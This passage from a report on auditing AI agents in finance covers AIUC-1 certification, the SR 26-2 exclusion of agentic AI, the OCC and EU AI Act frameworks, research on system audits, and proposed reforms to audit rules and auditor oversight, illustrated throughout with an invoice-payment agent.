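AIUC-1 goes further by covering reliability as well as security, safety, privacy, accountability and harm to society. Certified companies must repeat technical tests at least every three months, which suits a system that changes during the year better than a single annual test. But if the supplier replaces the model the day after a test, the certificate can be based on the old model's results for nearly three months.

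The company behind AIUC-1 also sells insurance for AI agents. This gives it a reason to set strict requirements, since it may have to pay when an agent fails, but also a reason to make certification easy, because every certified company is a potential customer. An auditor should therefore read the test results instead of relying on the certificate.

### Why American bank guidance leaves agents out

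Banks have managed the risks of statistical models under supervisory guidance since 2011. In April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced that guidance with SR 26-2, set out in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving".

The guidance also excludes deterministic rule-based software. If a bank used both systems from the invoice example, the guidance would cover neither the coded rule, which is too simple, nor the agent, which is too new. It would cover a statistical model that scores invoices for fraud.

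The exclusion leaves out several practices that would suit an agent well, and none of them depends on the model being a traditional one. The agencies describe sound practice as testing a model before its first use, comparing its output with real outcomes, monitoring it as conditions change and having independent experts challenge it. They also expect banks to validate models they buy from vendors, even if the vendor keeps the code secret.

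American Banker's opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* accepts that the old guidance did not fit language models and slowed their use, but objects that the agencies removed a framework without replacing it. Examiners will still ask banks how they test and monitor their agents, but the banks have no agreed answer to work towards. Hsu and colleagues argue that the exclusion makes it harder for regulators and banks to discuss agents in the same terms.

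The exclusion mainly deprives banks and examiners of a common vocabulary. It removes few binding protections because SR 26-2 is not enforceable. Its text says that banks will face no supervisory criticism for failing to follow it, although the agencies can still act against violations of law and unsafe practices. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell and American Banker's *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* both note that general expectations for risk management still apply to the excluded systems.

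The agencies said they would ask the public for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. That request was still planned as of 9 July, according to CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). Meanwhile, *U.S. bank regulators are making AI a core focus* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that examiners had begun to ask about AI governance, vendors and kill switches in routine examinations.

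In November one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), gave its examiners a framework that mainly covers the excluded systems. The framework, announced in the OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), uses that term for what the agency previously called AI. It has 16 components, including permitted use, vendor risk, testing, documentation and internal audit.

The OCC bases the level of control on what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system and how closely people supervise it, more than on technical sophistication. In its example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. By this reasoning, a bank should look at the invoice agent's 10,000-euro limit before looking at which model the agent uses.

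The OCC's framework creates no supervisory expectations for banks, according to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). But a bank that knows which 16 subjects an examiner may raise will probably prepare for all of them.

State regulators, who supervise about 79 percent of American banks, have similar material. Their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers that examiners may use (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). A group of attorneys general wants Congress to go in the opposite direction from the federal exclusion (Pape, 2026, *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*).

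### Assessment duties under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. In June 2026 the EU adopted amendments that postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | Example | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III | An agent that decides on consumer loans | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Products covered by the laws in Annex I | AI in a medical device | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

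The conformity assessment covers risk management, data, logging, human oversight and accuracy, among other things, and Article 43 determines who carries it out. For most uses in Annex III, including consumer credit, the provider reviews its own quality management system and technical documentation and signs a declaration. For biometric systems, the provider may do the same if it has fully applied the EU's harmonised standards. Otherwise, it needs a notified body, an outside organisation approved by a national authority, to do the assessment. Products in Annex I go through the existing procedure for their type.

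Ghanem and Al-Bander give a notified body their highest grade for independence from the company under review. This seems too generous, because a provider normally chooses and pays its own notified body, just as a company does with its external auditor.

The Act may also apply late to some agents, because a privately used system that is already in operation when the duties begin comes under them only after a significant change to its design. A bank that installs its lending agent in November 2027 would therefore need to decide whether each later model update is such a change. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) note in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that the Act is also ambiguous about when a company that builds on someone else's model has modified it enough to take on legal duties of its own.

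### Audits of whole systems in research and practice

Davis and colleagues looked for published audits that examine how the parts of an AI system work together, rather than test the model alone. They screened 4,259 documents and kept 58. Of these, 38 (65.5 percent) propose a way of auditing rather than apply an existing one. The proposals cover more than 28 approaches, including scorecards, simulations and software plug-ins.

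The 58 documents cover 33 different qualities, such as fairness, robustness and trust. The average document covers seven, and one lists 18. Technical performance is the most common, in 69 percent of them. Only three qualities deal specifically with how parts fit together:

| Quality | Share of documents | What an auditor might check for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Compatibility | 10.3% | Whether the connector passes on every page of a long invoice |
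| Completeness | 8.6% | Whether the tests include credit notes and foreign currencies |
| Oversight | 6.9% | Whether a manager has the authority to reject a payment |

Some documents also present a test of the model as a test of the system. One, presented as an audit of systems for diagnosing skin cancer, measures only the model's performance. For the invoice agent, this would be like showing that the model reads numbers correctly and concluding that the company pays the right amounts.

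Fewer than half of the documents use the word "auditor", and many of those do not specify the auditor's position or qualifications. Developers take part in 46.6 percent of the audits, often because nobody else has access to the data and model, so an external auditor could not rely much on the results.

The team searched the databases in November 2024, before most companies had agents, so the review cannot show how much practice has improved since. It also left out ISO and IEEE standards, and only three of its 58 documents deal with finance. But it explains why standard-setters have no established method to adopt. Researchers have proposed many methods and repeatedly tested few of them.

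In 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines the Dutch government's finances and performance, published an audit framework that combines IT general controls with questions about governance, the model and its data, privacy and ethics. In 2022 it applied the framework to nine algorithms that government bodies were using.

Three of the nine algorithms met all the basic requirements. The other six exposed the government to risks including poor control over the algorithm's performance, bias, data leaks and unauthorised access. The police did not check for bias in a system that predicted where crimes were likely. The office responsible for identity data had outsourced an algorithm that judged passport photographs. It had not agreed with the supplier who was responsible for what, and it could not check for itself whether the algorithm's judgements were correct.

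None of the nine was an AI agent, so the audit did not have to deal with a system that chooses its own steps. It does show that auditors can extend an IT audit to a trained model while keeping the general controls. An ordinary IT audit would also look for several of the faults, such as unclear contracts and weak access controls. A company that rents its invoice agent's model is in much the same position as the identity office.

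### Proposed amendments

Several rule changes would close specific gaps. Few have been formally proposed to a standard-setter, and some are recommendations to companies that a standard-setter could make binding.

| Change | Main source of the idea | Rules it would affect |
|---|---|---|
| Limit benchmarking | Deloitte comes closest | AS 2201, paragraphs B28 to B33 |
| Require notice of model updates | COSO | Supplier contracts and SOC 2 criteria |
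| Set minimum records for each run | COSO, with stricter versions from researchers | Audit evidence standards and the AI Act |
| Disclose the auditor's own AI model | Ghanem and Al-Bander | ISO/IEC 42006 and laws that require audits |
| Create a body to oversee AI auditors | Brundage and colleagues | New legislation |

**Benchmarking.** Deloitte warns companies that "set-and-forget" does not work for generative AI. The warning is about how management monitors its systems, but the same reasoning applies to an auditor who wants to reuse last year's test. The PCAOB could restrict benchmarking to controls that always give the same result for the same input. For other automated controls, the auditor would have to use a measured failure rate as the baseline and retest it each year.

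The strongest objection is that a careful auditor applying the existing factors in AS 2201 would not benchmark the invoice agent anyway. A rule about identical results could also mislead, because an agent in a reliable deterministic mode would qualify even though it might fail on an untested kind of invoice. The PCAOB could avoid this by also requiring the auditor to be able to identify all the conditions the control applies. Checking 59 exceptions takes a modest amount of time for one agent, but a company with 40 agents would need about 590 hours a year.

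COSO says changes by a vendor may require specific notification obligations or independent verification. A contract could require the vendor to give 30 days' notice of any change that might affect the model's answers.

Suppliers would object that they adjust their servers constantly and cannot know which changes matter to a customer's invoices. Customers would stop reading the notices if suppliers announced every change, but announcing only material changes would require suppliers to judge materiality for thousands of different uses. Suppliers also cannot wait 30 days to repair a security flaw. A better rule would require advance notice of new model versions, prompt notice after urgent repairs, and an identifier in each answer that changes whenever the model or its settings do.

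Customers could respond to a notice with little work. The company already has 312 past invoices with known answers, and software can compare the agent's new decisions with those answers. If ten differ, a clerk would need about two and a half hours to examine them, at 15 minutes each. The supplier would have more to do, because it would have to keep the old version running during the notice period.

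Suppliers should also give notice before they withdraw access. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost access to Claude without warning, which disrupted more than 60 accounts. Belo could appeal only through an online form. If an invoice agent lost its model this way, it would stop working, and the company would need clerks or a second model to pay its invoices.

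**Run records.** COSO asks companies to keep prompts, inputs, outputs, sources, model versions and any confidence scores, as far as a control requires them. A standard could make this list a fixed minimum. Ghanem and Al-Bander would add a declaration of scope and protection against tampering, which Article 12 of the AI Act does not require.

COSO itself raises the main objection, that documentation should not become so extensive that it cancels the benefit of using AI. A full record makes sense for a payment but not for every draft email. Thieves could also target the records. A standard could require the full minimum record only for runs in which an agent moves money, changes data or alters permissions. Most of the cost would come from restricting access to the records and deleting them on time.

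Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor check the tools for bias. The city's definition of independence covers the auditor's relationships with the companies involved, but not whether the auditor uses the same AI model as the tool. A British government toolkit from September 2026 has a similar gap, because it suggests testing by people "independent from the AI project team" without specifying how independent they should be.

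Ghanem and Al-Bander want audit reports to include their three independence grades, which they say would add three integers to each relevant entry in the British toolkit. Recording the grades takes little work, but an audit firm that shares a model with its client may have to license another one or have people redo the work. Suppliers may also refuse to disclose which model they use. More seriously, nobody has calibrated the grades against real audits, so a required minimum could exclude a better audit and accept a worse one. Regulators could start by requiring disclosure of the grades without setting a minimum.

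**Oversight of auditors.** Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the PCAOB. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, use standard contract terms so that companies cannot shop for a lenient auditor, and observe a waiting period before moving between audit work and the AI industry. Their proposal concerns audits of AI developers, but a similar body could oversee firms that certify agents.

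The hardest problem is finding enough qualified people. Many of those who understand these models best work for the companies that build them, and strict waiting periods would exclude some of them. A new body could also write standards more slowly than the technology changes, or lose political support. In 2025 the US House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and move its duties to the securities regulator, although the Senate later dropped the proposal.

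The PCAOB's 2025 budget was about 400 million dollars, mostly from fees on listed companies. A body that oversaw a few dozen AI auditors would need far less, but each AI developer might still pay a substantial fee because so few would share the cost. Brundage and colleagues suggest a cheaper step, in which AI companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers fund public assessments of existing audits. This could begin without a new law, provided the audited companies did not choose the assessors.
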